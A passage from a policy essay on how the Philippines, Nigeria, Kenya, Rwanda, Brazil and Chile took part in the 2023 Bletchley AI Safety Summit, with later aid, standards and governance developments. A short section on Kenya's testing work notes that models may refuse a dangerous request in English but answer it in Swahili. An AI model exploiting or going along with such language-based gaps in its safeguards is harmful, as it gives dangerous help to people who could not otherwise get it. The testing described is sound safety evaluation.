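- more contact with the people and organisations that AI policy affects;
- knowledge exchange.

According to the release, these were also among the objectives for the Philippines' participation at Bletchley. It does not specify whether the department or the embassy set them. All four are broadly forms of capacity building, and a country could pursue them all without taking a view on catastrophic risk. The ambassador, Laure Beaufils, mentioned both jobs and investment in safety, and hoped to work with the Philippines on standards and a taskforce drawn from several government agencies.

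Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, an undersecretary at the technology department, had priorities closer to the host's agenda. She wanted to use AI for everyone's benefit and guard against its misuse. She said that by sending its secretary, Ivan John Uy, the department hoped to learn, share research and good practice, and work with other countries on "coherent and clear standards and metrics".

Here, a standard is an agreed requirement or procedure, such as a method for checking whether a system treats two groups of people equally. A metric is the measure itself, such as the difference in error rates between the groups. Common standards are especially useful to a country that buys most of its AI from abroad. A Philippine hospital could compare two products by their test results without running the tests itself. But if nobody had tested the products on Filipino patients or in Philippine languages, the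 results might mislead it, so the Philippines also had a reason to help design the tests.

Batapa-Sigue asked to learn and contribute, which was a more modest position than India's or Indonesia's. India wanted other countries to accept its judgement of which models were safe, and Indonesia wanted to change who wrote the communiqués. Her request fitted the summit well, since the Declaration also calls for evaluation metrics, but the Philippines was not among the governments that met on the second day to discuss testing.

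### Uy after the summit

No speech or statement by Uy at Bletchley appears to be public. The evidence that he was due to attend is the British release of October. The Philippine news site Rappler covered the Declaration in some detail and listed the Philippines among the countries that had agreed to it, but quoted no Philippine official. Batapa-Sigue's October remarks are therefore evidence of what the department hoped for, but not of what Uy told the other ministers, if he spoke at all.

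Uy's nearest public remark came on 15 November 2023 in San Francisco, where he was travelling with President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to RTVM (2023), the presidential broadcaster, Uy said after Marcos met technology companies and investors that the Philippines would have to "build up our capacity, our skillset and digital workforce". He wanted workers who could use AI and understood cybersecurity. His reason was economic. The Philippines is a leading provider of outsourced business services, such as call centres, and AI could take over part of that work or make its workers more productive. The remark matches the Manila aims on training, but Uy was not talking about Bletchley.

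By March 2024 he was looking forward to the next summit. A press release from the Philippine Embassy in Seoul (2024) described his country as one of 27 that "sit on the board of AI Safety". No such board existed, and the embassy may have meant the countries that had attended Bletchley or the expert panel for Yoshua Bengio's scientific report.

That panel gave the Philippines a more equal role than the testing agreement did. In a 2025 account of the department's work, Batapa-Sigue wrote that Dominic Vincent Ligot, of the Philippine company CirroLytix, was a recognised contributor to the International AI Safety Report. She also described a training programme on AI governance with the Alan Turing Institute and the British embassy. Britain had provided some of the training that participants in the Manila roundtable had wanted, although she did not give its size or cost. Batapa-Sigue had been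 one of the two officials in charge of this work before she left the department, so her judgement that the country had a "strong, credible, and active voice" is not independent.

She was still interested in standards in March 2025, when she took part in a London summit run by the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative. As Batapa-Sigue (2025) recounts in *Driving Global AI Cooperation*, she presented EUREKA, a Philippine framework that covers education, universal access, responsible AI and adaptable rules. The Philippines now had its own framework to offer, but it consisted of policy principles rather than the kind of technical measure she had talked about in 2023.

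The taskforce took longer. In November 2026, three years after Beaufils raised the idea, Marcos signed an executive order adopting a national framework for governing AI and creating a council of government agencies to coordinate it, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026).

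## Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda: producing AI and the AI for Development fund

Rwanda's minister, Paula Ingabire, wanted Africans to make AI themselves, whereas Indonesia wanted companies to pass the technology on to poorer countries. The ministers from Nigeria and Kenya, the only other African states at the summit, also talked mostly about opportunity. But much of what the three ministers are known to have said that week comes from a British press release about aid, which is weaker evidence of their views on AI safety than a speech to the other delegates would be.

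### Tijani's speech and the supplied quotations

In October 2023, before the summit, Kumar Iyer, a senior official at Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, told young innovators in Lagos that the British and Nigerian governments would work together on the risks of AI models, according to Nairametrics' *UK to partner with Nigeria on AI safety, security risks* (2023). Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister of communications, innovation and digital economy, then represented his country at Bletchley, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria, 27 other countries sign ‘Bletchley Declaration’ on AI safety*.

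Of the three ministers, only Tijani has a reported speech at the summit. According to Condia, he said AI gave his generation a chance to create "ubiquitous access to insights and intelligence for global development", but that people had to remain aware of the need to develop it safely, ethically and inclusively. Quenum has a slightly longer extract, in which Tijani first said that digital technologies were bringing "significant transformation" to the world. The extracts total three sentences, and he names no particular risk in them.

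Donelan had told delegates that addressing the risks was the only way to unlock the opportunities. Tijani started with the opportunity and mentioned safety as something to keep in mind while pursuing it. This is at most a difference of emphasis, and three sentences are limited evidence. He wanted AI to provide access to knowledge, which Nigerians could get from a good foreign model if they could afford it.

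It is less clear where Tijani made a second statement. In the UK government's 1 November press release on AI for development, he called AI "an unprecedented opportunity" to apply knowledge to social and economic problems, and said policymakers had to make sure Nigeria could take part in creating value from it. TheCable's *Nigeria joins $100 million global partnership to leverage AI for development*, which relies on a statement from his ministry, has a longer version and says he was speaking at the summit. But Daily Trust's *Bletchley Declaration* and Arise News' *28 Countries Agree To Safe and Responsible Development of Frontier AI* print the same words, drawing on a statement from the British Deputy High Commission in Nigeria. Tijani's office probably supplied the text in advance, though he may also have read it out, since Britain was due to unveil the aid programme at the summit that day.

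The two British statements also used Tijani's quotation differently. In the London statement he was welcoming an aid programme, but the statement in Nigeria placed the quotation among comments on the Bletchley Declaration. Newspaper readers there could easily have thought he was welcoming an agreement on frontier risk, although he does not mention risk in the quotation.

Condia and Quenum also printed several remarks near the news from Bletchley that seem to have come from other occasions:

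| Remark | Speaker | Subject or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda wants to lead Africa in experimenting with and developing trustworthy AI | Paula Ingabire | Rwanda's national AI policy of April 2023 |
| Rwanda is "at the forefront of policy" | Arnu Pretorius of the AI company InstaDeep | The company's choice of Rwanda as its African research hub |
| Kenya needs a carefully thought-out and inclusive approach to AI | Bulelani Jili, a doctoral fellow at Harvard | Kenyan policy on AI |
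| Nigeria is "a nation of innovators and entrepreneurs" | Bosun Tijani | A Nigerian grant scheme for AI research, launched in October 2023 |
| Developing countries need access to AI most | António Guterres, UN secretary-general | A new UN advisory body on AI |

### Ingabire's case for producing AI

Ingabire's main statement also comes from the British press release. She argued that Africa had fallen behind in earlier technological revolutions because it lacked "local production and value addition capacity". Adding value means doing the more profitable stages of the work at home, such as roasting coffee before exporting it. By this reasoning, if AI is another such revolution, Africans will fall behind again unless they produce some of it. She therefore offered Rwanda as a "proof of concept hub" where Africans could develop products for the whole continent. She welcomed the British programme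 because it would help African countries become "producers, not just consumers".

The historical premise is plausible, but a lack of local production can't be the whole explanation. Many African countries also had little capital or electricity and were under colonial rule for part of the period, all of which held back production. People can also gain a great deal from technology their country imports, and Dowden had made a similar point at the United Nations. Ingabire could answer that the countries that made the technology still received the largest profits and had the power to decide what it was for.

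Her conclusion also depends on what counts as producing AI. The most demanding form is designing chips and training frontier models, which only a few companies can afford. The least demanding is building a farming or health app that runs on an American company's model, which is cheap, but the company can raise its prices or withdraw the model. Collecting data in African languages and training smaller models on it fall in between. A country can become more independent gradually, and Ingabire's phrase "not just consumers" suggests she expected to keep importing some AI.

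According to Condia, Rwanda had earmarked about $76.5 million of its own money over five years for its national AI policy, about three-quarters of what the donors announced for all of Africa.

Ingabire's argument is independent of the British framing, because Africa could still be buying AI from abroad and earning little from it even if every frontier model were perfectly safe. But her plan creates a need for regulation, because if companies and researchers try out new products in Rwanda before other countries, Rwandans will be the first to run into their faults.

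Nigeria and Kenya later used much the same language. In Condia's *Africa can’t afford to be left behind in AI* (2025), Tijani warned that the continent could fall further behind if it only consumed technology. Kenya's national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 aims to make the country a net exporter of home-grown AI, according to the International Science Council (2026), which represents scientific organisations. In The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said the country was moving "from being merely a user to a creator of technology".

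The moderator of a later panel described the Bletchley summit as an attempt at a global compact on risk and asked whether one was possible. Ingabire answered that it was, but that it had to reflect different cultures and languages, according to Digital Watch's record of the discussion, *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*.

### Owalo on opportunity and preparedness

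In the same release, the Kenyan minister, Eliud Owalo, said a broad coalition of partners would open up opportunities and broaden preparedness for risks. He also said the partnership would keep developing countries from being "left behind in the AI revolution".

He was the only one of the three to mention risk in that release. Unlike the British, he did not make safety a condition for benefits, since he expected the same partnership to deliver both. The word "preparedness" also suggests a country getting ready for something others have made. This was realistic for Kenya, because no Kenyan regulator could tell an American company how to train a model.

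Owalo did not specify the risks, but Kenya had a recent case of present harm involving a foreign company. Condia reports that about two months before the summit, the government stopped Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's eyes, from signing up new users while officials looked into privacy and security.

In *Complex negotiations require a more strategic approach*, an undated Global Economic Governance Programme interview on digital policy, Owalo said the difficulty of regulating technology partners based outside Kenya was one of the obstacles to digital sovereignty. By this he meant the country's control over its own infrastructure, systems and data. The British government made a similar cross-border argument for holding the summit. Owalo also thought foreign technology projects should include substantial local training. He was not discussing AI or Bletchley, but the interview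 gives a better idea of his priorities than two sentences in a press release.

By 2025 a more senior Kenyan politician was stressing AI's opportunities far more than its risks. Etyang (2025), in *Mudavadi*, reports that Musalia Mudavadi, Kenya's prime cabinet secretary, told an AI summit in Rwanda that Africans should not be "driven by fear". He wanted Kenya to lead in developing AI models, supported by data centres and an electricity grid that he said was about 93 per cent green. He also admitted that African governments lacked the money to do this alone and needed private companies.

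### The AI for Development programme

The donors announced £80 million (about $100 million) for AI in Africa over five years, of which Britain would contribute £38 million. The press release lists the other funders as Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and unspecified partners in Africa, but does not include their individual shares. Google and Microsoft provided supportive quotations but did not promise a particular sum.

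The programme partly continued an older one, AI4D Africa. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries, had launched it with the Swedish aid agency in 2020. According to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, AI4D Africa had a budget of 20 million Canadian dollars and paid for three university laboratories, three policy research centres and nearly 100 local projects. IDRC also manages the new programme, which makes grants to universities, policy researchers and groups of innovators. The British-funded phase started in April 2024, five months after Bletchley, and is due to end in March 2029.

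The £80 million was small for its purpose. Over five years it averaged £16 million a year for a continent, which could pay for students, data and small projects but could not make Africa a producer of frontier models.

Still, the fund involved actual money, whereas the governments that agreed to the Declaration had only welcomed help for developing countries. The release also included specific commitments to support postgraduate research skills and local data sets in Nigeria and to help expand successful projects in Kenya. It included none specifically for Rwanda, although Ingabire's quotation was the most enthusiastic of the three.

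### What the programme had delivered by 2026

FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), an annual review covering the year to March 2025, gives the most detailed account of the results. The table compares the five goals announced at Bletchley with the review and later IDRC statements.

| Goal announced in November 2023 | Reported results |
|---|---|
| Unlock AI's benefits for the 700 million speakers of 46 African languages | An £8 million languages hub, funded jointly with the Gates Foundation; most of the data work still waiting to launch in spring 2025 |
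| Make at least five African countries influential in the global debate on AI | Researchers helped to draft the African Union's AI strategy; three joined a UN scientific panel in 2026 |
| Create or expand at least eight AI laboratories at African universities | Ten with British support, two of which had not yet opened in April 2025 |
| Help at least ten countries create sound regulatory frameworks | Research informed 11 policies or regulations; researchers helped to draft six national strategies |
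| Lower the barriers for African innovators | 13 innovators in a mentoring scheme |

The laboratories are the clearest success. Within 18 months of the summit, Britain was supporting eight, the minimum it had promised, not counting two that had not opened. Some of the eight already existed, but the goal covered expanding laboratories as well as opening them.

The number of labs in the wider network is slightly uncertain. The FCDO counted 12 in April 2025, including two that only IDRC funded. That autumn, IDRC announced a new hub at the University of Cape Town and called it the twelfth. The April count may have included labs still being planned.

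Progress on regulation is harder to judge, because a national strategy mostly sets out what a government hopes to do rather than rules companies must follow. The six strategies were those of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa. Nigeria and Kenya, two of the eight states, had come to Bletchley without one. In February 2026 Kenya still had no specific AI law and relied on its Data Protection Act of 2019, according to the International Science Council.

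The languages goal was the furthest from being met. Researchers had produced six data sets by March 2025, and the only one about language consisted of recordings of people in Ghana speaking English. It could help software understand Ghanaian accents, but it would not help someone who speaks one of the 46 African languages and no English.

The review gave the programme a score of A+, above expectations. However, FCDO staff who ran the programme led the review, and some of the targets were easy to beat. For example, the target was for people to seek out African institutions for their expertise 20 times, and they did so 67 times. The reviewers recommended more realistic milestones. They also reported that the programme had reached only about 1,100 people, through health projects that dated from the earlier programme, though most of the first year went on choosing partners and starting projects.

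Of the three countries, Kenya got the most from the programme, with a laboratory, a policy centre for East Africa and a research network on food security. The programme also supported software that translates spoken English into Kenyan Sign Language, and an HIV chatbot, built by the University of Embu, that works in English, Swahili and the slang Sheng. About 500 young people had used the chatbot. In Nigeria, the programme supported a tool that researchers designed with women smallholders for growing and selling the Nsukka yellow pepper. The Nigerian university laboratory had not opened. Rwanda had a laboratory.

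IDRC reported that in February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the lead researchers of three AI4D laboratories to its new scientific panel on AI. One of them, Tegawendé Bissyandé, works at a lab in Burkina Faso that is funded only by IDRC, not by Britain.

By this time the programme was also funding work on safety. The new Cape Town hub, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, aims to represent African priorities in the global debate on AI safety. The Global Center on AI Governance, which runs the hub with the university, had earlier published a white paper on an African agenda for AI safety, led by the researcher Samuel Segun. The British government had presented development and safety as separate activities in the same week in 2023, but one of its development grants was now helping Africans decide what AI safety should mean for them.

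### The loss of USAID and the British aid cuts

The United States joined the 2023 announcement through its aid agency, USAID, which later helped to fund a new project on computing power. The Trump administration then froze most foreign aid in January 2025 and closed the agency that July. The FCDO's review describes USAID's involvement in the donors' group as "previous", and USAID is not on IDRC's later list of the group's members, which are IDRC, the FCDO, Germany's development ministry and the Gates Foundation.

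The cost to Africa is hard to calculate because nobody published the American share of the £80 million. Computing power was probably the part of the programme most at risk. It is expensive, the press release had promised it, and IDRC was already talking to the Canadian government about more money for it in early 2025. USAID had pledged $3.8 million in November 2024 for safe AI in its partner countries, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency. The freeze came two months later, and it is unclear how much of the pledge USAID spent.

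In February 2025 Britain announced its own cuts, which would reduce aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027. The review two months later does not mention them. By then Britain's budget for the programme had grown from £38 million to £53 million. The extra money was probably for Asia, since Britain and Canada had announced £20 million in 2024 to extend the programme to the Indo-Pacific, according to a timeline published by AI4D. IDRC describes the new area as the poorer countries of South and Southeast Asia and the Pacific, which would include India and, at the time, the Philippines.

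By April 2025, after the first of the programme's five years, Britain had paid out about £6.5 million, 12 per cent of its budget for the programme. To use the full amount, it would have to spend nearly twice as much in each remaining year while its aid budget was shrinking. There is no public sign that it has cut the programme. The British aid tracker, FCDO's *AI for Development*, still listed it as active in early 2026, and FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs* announced further research on weather warnings, crops and new medicines that builds on it. But neither gives current spending, so it is unclear whether the promised money is arriving.

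This uncertainty is also a problem for Ingabire's argument, because a country that produces AI with foreign grants depends on foreign budgets instead of foreign products. The International Science Council found that most of Kenya's AI research money still came from foreign grants and multinational companies, while the government planned for the country to become an exporter.

### A guest from Lagos

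Few African participants at Bletchley came from outside government. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* described the Global South's non-governmental representation as "middling at best". Rise Networks, the Lagos organisation on the guest list, works on data and AI for development. In *Of Guardrails, Sandboxes & Human Centred Artificial Intelligence*, its founder, Toyosi Akerele-Ogunsiji, gives a rare named account of what someone said in the closed roundtables.

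In the fourth roundtable, on integrating frontier AI into society, she argued that countries with less data and weaker technical and human capabilities face a greater risk from misuse of frontier AI. She gave no evidence, but the reasoning is sound, since a cyber-attack does more damage to a hospital without a backup system or security staff. Her point is closer to the British case than anything on record from the three ministers, because it is about misuse of frontier AI. It also gives Britain a safety reason to pay for skills and institutions in poorer countries.

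In the sixth roundtable, on national policy, she said that technology that "excludes the majority of its beneficiaries from contributing to its formation" endangers society. She wanted governments to find ways for citizens of all classes to examine new technologies. The official summaries name no speakers, but her account shows that at least one African guest raised concerns about inequality and exclusion in these two sessions.

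Akerele-Ogunsiji also strongly favoured openly released models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed with her on X that open-source AI was "particularly crucial for developing countries". She also cited Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, who argued that open models were compatible with safeguards and were then the public's only means of holding AI to account. Her support for open models is hard to reconcile with her warning about AI in the wrong hands, because anyone, including a criminal, can download one. She may have thought public scrutiny was worth the added risk, but she did not discuss the conflict.

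Her recommendations for Nigeria and Africa covered education, data centres, fast internet connections, ethics training, public knowledge of AI and policies that include the poor. On safety, she called for rules that match local values and international human rights. She did not propose that African governments test frontier models or prepare for a loss of control over AI.

Her notes combine what she heard with speeches, social media posts and comments from colleagues, so some of her summary may not come from the summit. She wrote that Tijani discussed infrastructure and policy and thanked Britain for the aid programme. But she also credited him with the line about innovators and entrepreneurs, which Condia had quoted from an October statement, and her references include one of his LinkedIn posts.

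Her accounts, read with the same caution, fill two gaps in the official record. She described the Philippine secretary Ivan John Uy as speaking about digital skills and retraining, and outlined the EUREKA framework that Batapa-Sigue later presented in London. This is the only known account of Uy's views from Bletchley. She also named Philip Thigo twice in photo captions, among other guests. Thigo was then a Kenyan member of the UN's advisory body on AI, so he could have attended for Kenya, for that body or for both.

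Her notes include an objection to Ingabire's position from Omar Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI. He argued that a country does not need to start from scratch if it can adapt another country's working AI product to local conditions. Adapting a product would save a poor country money but leave most of the expertise with the original maker. The two views are compatible if a country adapts foreign models for most purposes and spends its own research money on needs that foreign companies neglect, such as local languages.

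### Kenya in the network of safety institutes

African languages also gave Kenya a role in testing AI. In November 2024 it became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brings together government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Kenya was the only one of the ten members that had not taken part in the agreement on safety testing at Bletchley.

Kenya was a late choice for the network. When the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, Germany and Italy were possible members. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a report from the American research organisation CSIS, says the United States confirmed in September that Kenya would take the last place instead. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as safety institutes and "government mandated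 offices", so a country did not need a fully developed institute to join.

The network's first three subjects were synthetic content such as deepfakes, the testing of general-purpose models, and risk assessments for advanced AI. It also made global inclusion a priority. Patience Mabonga's report for Kenya's state news agency, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, says Thigo represented Kenya, the only African member, at the first meeting in San Francisco. He told a plenary session that the network wanted shared approaches to safety that would make the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations". This was fairly close to the British framing, but with more emphasis on who would benefit.

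The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first joint test, a pilot that the members completed before that meeting. Kenya had a more visible part in later tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a test of how well models' safeguards worked in different languages, and includes a chapter on Kiswahili (Swahili). Such tests matter because a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. Testers who speak the language can also better judge whether an answer is harmful or just badly worded.

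Kenya's institute then contributed the Swahili section of *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. In the Swahili part, two models acted as agents and two others judged their behaviour. Some simulated users were openly malicious. Others meant no harm but gave unclear or risky instructions, or asked for tasks that could become dangerous if done carelessly. The Kenyan contributors pointed out that people in East Africa use Swahili in health care, education and banking, where such mistakes would matter.

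These contributions do not show how much influence Kenya had over the design of the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) distinguishes between institutes that design a test, institutes that run the models, and the problems that tests have with particular languages. It examined the network's three published exercises and found none after the one in July 2025.

The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator and Kenya remained a member, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported that the members had completed their first guidance for outside evaluators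 and met in Seoul. It also listed separate papers by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes. The French paper recommends that evaluators who are short of time, computing power and expertise start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something.

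## Brazil and Chile: two signatures and a regional declaration

The Spanish news site ESMARTCITY (2023) listed Brazil and Chile among the signatories a few days after the Bletchley summit. Neither government appears to have published a speech or statement from the meeting, and no Portuguese, Spanish or English source appears to name either country's representative. Kenya's minister supplied a quotation for the week of the summit, but Brazil and Chile don't seem to have done so. It is uncertain whether a Chilean minister travelled to the summit, since Britain's list of confirmed attendees did not include Chile.

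A delegate from either country may have spoken in a closed roundtable, but the Declaration does not show what they said. The nearest dated evidence is a regional declaration that both countries joined a week before the summit and, for Brazil, a July 2023 speech at the United Nations.

### The Santiago Declaration

Aisén Etcheverry, Chile's science minister, hosted ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean on 23 and 24 October 2023. UNESCO and CAF, a regional development bank, provided money and technical help. The meeting, the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe, produced the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), or Santiago Declaration. Twenty states agreed to it, according to *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a notice from InvestChile, the Chilean agency that promotes foreign investment.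 They included Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Cuba, Venezuela and St Lucia.

Brazil and Chile are the only Latin American and Caribbean countries on the UK government's list for the Bletchley Declaration, while 20 of the region's 33 states joined the Santiago text. Governments seem to have settled the Bletchley wording in the same week, so Brazil was probably considering both texts at once.

| Subject | Santiago | Bletchley |
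|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Human rights law and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI | AI that is safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible |
| Dangers | Discrimination, effects on work, loss of privacy, harm to democracy, new inequalities | Bias, loss of privacy, deceptive content, possibly catastrophic harm from frontier AI |
| Regulation | Begin to analyse whether new laws are necessary | Risk-based national policies, with a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach |
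| Responsibility | Due diligence by everyone who designs, develops or uses AI | A "particularly strong responsibility" for frontier developers |
| Computing power | Sharing it is "advisable" | Not mentioned |
| Next step | A working group to prepare a regional AI council | A research network and a meeting in 2024 |

The Santiago Declaration takes most of its principles from UNESCO. Safety is one of about a dozen, alongside gender equality, accessibility and human oversight. The declaration does not mention frontier models, biological weapons or people losing control of AI, though it does not rule out such dangers. The Bletchley paragraph on present harms covers many of the same principles, and the paragraph on frontier risk would have been an addition to them, so a government could accept both texts without changing its position.

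The officials wrote that many scenarios were "still unthought of" and that governments had to anticipate them using the best available evidence. The British argument was similar on this point, but the British government concluded that states should learn to test frontier models, while the officials in Santiago concluded that people might need new rights and new regulations.

The text is more distinctive on the region's place in the AI economy. The officials said it was urgent that AI made for Latin America and the Caribbean reflect the region's particular cultures. They wanted people in the region to take part in research and development, and not just produce raw data or do "manual annotations with low added value". Annotation means labelling material, such as photographs, so that a model can learn from it. Paula Ingabire of Rwanda made much the same case for producing AI a week later. The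 Santiago text does not mention languages, which is surprising because millions of people in the region speak Indigenous ones.

The officials also complained that developing countries had been absent or badly represented in global technology governance. Bletchley helped a little by including two of the 20 countries, but the others had not authorised Brazil or Chile to speak for them. The Santiago Declaration only suggests that countries could benefit from coordinating their positions, and the working group, which Chile was to lead, was not due to meet until the first half of 2024.

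Etcheverry seems to have had forums other than the British summit in mind for the regional bloc. In Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023), she said that the United Nations would present a proposal on AI governance by December and that it would be "historic" if Latin America arrived as a bloc. La Región Hoy quoted her as saying that the discussion was happening at the OECD, the United Nations and UNESCO, where she hoped Chile would represent the region. She did not mention the British summit in either set of remarks, although it was about a week away.

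InvestChile also used the declaration to promote Chile as a regional leader in AI, citing an index that the country's own national AI centre had prepared with support from a UN commission. Etcheverry was still stressing ethics nine months later. "We want to lead from the awareness of the importance of ethics," she said in Marca Chile's *Chile establishes itself as a leader in artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2024). None of these remarks shows what she thought about catastrophic risk.

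### Brazil's view before the summit

The record is better for Brazil because the United Nations publishes transcripts of the Security Council's public meetings. On 18 July 2023 Britain chaired a meeting on AI and used it to announce the summit. Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, spoke later in the meeting, according to the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023).

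Danese read the Council an opening paragraph about AI's risks and opportunities, then said that ChatGPT had written it. He said it had "conceptual imprecisions" but showed how sophisticated such tools had become. He argued that developers had built AI mostly for civilian purposes, so its largest effects would probably come from peaceful uses and the Council should not "overly securitize" the subject. He thought the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, was the best forum for a long-term discussion, because understanding a technology that affects every part of life required a wide range of views. He also called the United Nations the only organisation capable of promoting the global coordination that AI needed.

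Danese was comparing two UN bodies and did not comment on the British plan, though the same reasoning could count against a small summit on safety. Brazil could evidently prefer the United Nations and still take part in smaller groups. It went to Bletchley, and it had belonged to the Global Partnership on AI since 2020, according to the Brazilian science ministry's *Minister invited to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence meeting in Belgrade* (MCTI, 2024).

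Danese was closer to Sunak on severe risks than the Santiago text was. He gave "a very stern warning" about combining AI with weapons of mass destruction. He was alarmed by reports that AI-assisted systems could develop new poisonous compounds within hours and design new pathogens, and he opposed linking AI to nuclear weapons. He also insisted on "meaningful human control", by which he meant that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. He did not suggest that an AI system might escape its operators.

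The speech is good evidence that Brazil took catastrophic misuse seriously in 2023, but weaker evidence of its priorities at Bletchley, because Danese was addressing a meeting about international security, where weapons were an obvious subject.

### The later case for the United Nations

After Bletchley, Brazil's leaders talked more about who controlled AI. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told a G7 session in June 2024 that existing governance institutions "perpetuate privileges", and proposed a representative global system so that everyone would share AI's benefits, as Verdélio (2024) reported for Agência Brasil. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, warned that AI could seriously affect democracy if left unchecked "in the hands of a few actors". According to a ministry release that O Mundo Diplomático republished, he called for developing countries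 to be adequately represented and for institutions such as the United Nations to be involved.

Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025, and in July the group's leaders issued a statement on AI governance that put the United Nations at the centre. They wrote that governments must avoid fragmented and duplicate efforts "at all costs", and that a growing number of separate initiatives could worsen inequalities between countries. This is a reasonable concern for a poor country, which may not have enough specialists to send to every meeting. But India agreed to the statement while preparing to host the next AI summit, so not every member can have thought that separate summits were harmful.

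The BRICS leaders also called for a prudent approach to artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that could match people at most intellectual work. They warned that a few actors might control it, which could deepen inequality and make other countries dependent on those actors. They wanted humans to keep ultimate authority over AI and mentioned "long-term risks", but did not describe a loss of control.

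Their plan gave the United Nations a limited role. They wanted global governance to respect sovereignty and operate under national regulations, so the United Nations could coordinate governments but hardly overrule one. This would guarantee Brazil a voice but do little to restrain a frontier developer whose own government refused to act. The AI summits have the same weakness and include fewer countries.

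Lula made the strongest version of the argument in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He mentioned the Global Partnership and China's plan for an AI cooperation organisation, then said that "none of these forums can replace the universality of the United Nations", according to the news agency ANBA. His examples of harm included disinformation, hate speech and femicide. *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) reports that he also accused a handful of conglomerates of taking people's data without giving enough back, and said that when only a few control algorithms and infrastructure, the result is "domination".

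These statements do not show what Brazil's government thought in November 2023. Vieira spoke 15 months after Bletchley, and Lula spoke in New Delhi 27 months after it. The BRICS text was a compromise with other governments, including China and India. Danese's speech does show that Brazil already preferred the United Nations before the British summit. But he did not complain about concentrated corporate power or the loss of national data, and his speech mentioned inequality only in the paragraph written by ChatGPT. Brazil had accepted language on "autonomy and independence" in Santiago, so its government may already have had some of Lula's later concerns, but no public evidence shows that its delegate raised them at Bletchley.

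Brazil's response to the New Delhi summit declaration is another reason not to infer its views from its endorsements. Dias found that the declaration mentioned neither the United Nations nor multilateralism, the causes Lula had come to promote. Lula was reportedly reluctant to accept it, but Brazil endorsed it. James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist whom Dias quotes, thought the declaration prepared the way for large technology companies and powerful states to govern AI between them. Lula had his own reasons to deal with those companies, and after his speech he discussed attracting data centre investment to Brazil with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

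### Brazilian analysts on the summits

Rafael Zanatta, co-director of the research and advocacy group Data Privacy Brasil, described the summits as, to some extent, a "diplomatic fair". Zanatta (2025) explained in *Briefing sobre a Cúpula de Impacto de IA de 2026* that neither Bletchley nor Paris had an established institution behind it. The host could largely organise the event as it liked, and governments also used the occasion to negotiate over who would host future summits.

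This informality helps explain why so little is known about Brazil and Chile at Bletchley. The Security Council has a standing procedure for publishing what ambassadors say, whereas at Bletchley the host decided what to publish. The informality probably also made it easier for Britain to arrange a summit within months and get the United States and China to attend.

Zanatta mainly complained that the summits, unlike the UN's Internet Governance Forum, had no formal way for civil society to take part. Organisations had to arrange their own access through research institutes and sympathetic officials. He advised them to send proposed wording to delegations well in advance, which was sensible because governments had finished the Bletchley text early.

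He also criticised Bletchley's idea of safety, drawing on work by the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi. He argued that making catastrophic harm from frontier models the main concern pushed aside harms already happening, especially in countries with weak institutions, though he did not deny that such models might cause catastrophe. Data Privacy Brasil wanted "AI safety" to include protecting elections from disinformation and protecting the workers who label data and moderate content, often for low pay and with repeated exposure to violent material. Zanatta argued that an AI system is not safe if making it depends on exploiting people.

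That is a strong moral case for better working conditions, but it uses one word for two separate questions. A company could treat its data workers well and still release a model that helps someone build a weapon. Governments would need different tests and laws for each problem.

In a 2025 report supported by CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign policy research centre, the Rio research institute ITS proposed instead that Brazil create an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute". The new institute would study risks and benefits together, adapt existing tests and work with the safety institutes other countries had founded after Bletchley. It would advise the government and companies but have no power to regulate. Microsoft, which as an AI company has an interest in how Brazil regulates the technology, paid for part of the report.

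## How far the ministers departed from the British framing

No minister from the eight states is on record at Bletchley as either warning or denying that AI could cause a catastrophe. The table below shows whether each delegation named catastrophic risk or loss of control, named present harms, asked for access to AI, asked for help with capacity, or objected to the summit or to the way Britain drafted the Declaration.

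### The rules and the table

A statement counts if someone made it for a delegation at the summit, or if a government issued or supplied it for the summit in the weeks before. The labels describe the source:

- "Spoken" means that a news outlet reported the words as part of a speech at Bletchley.
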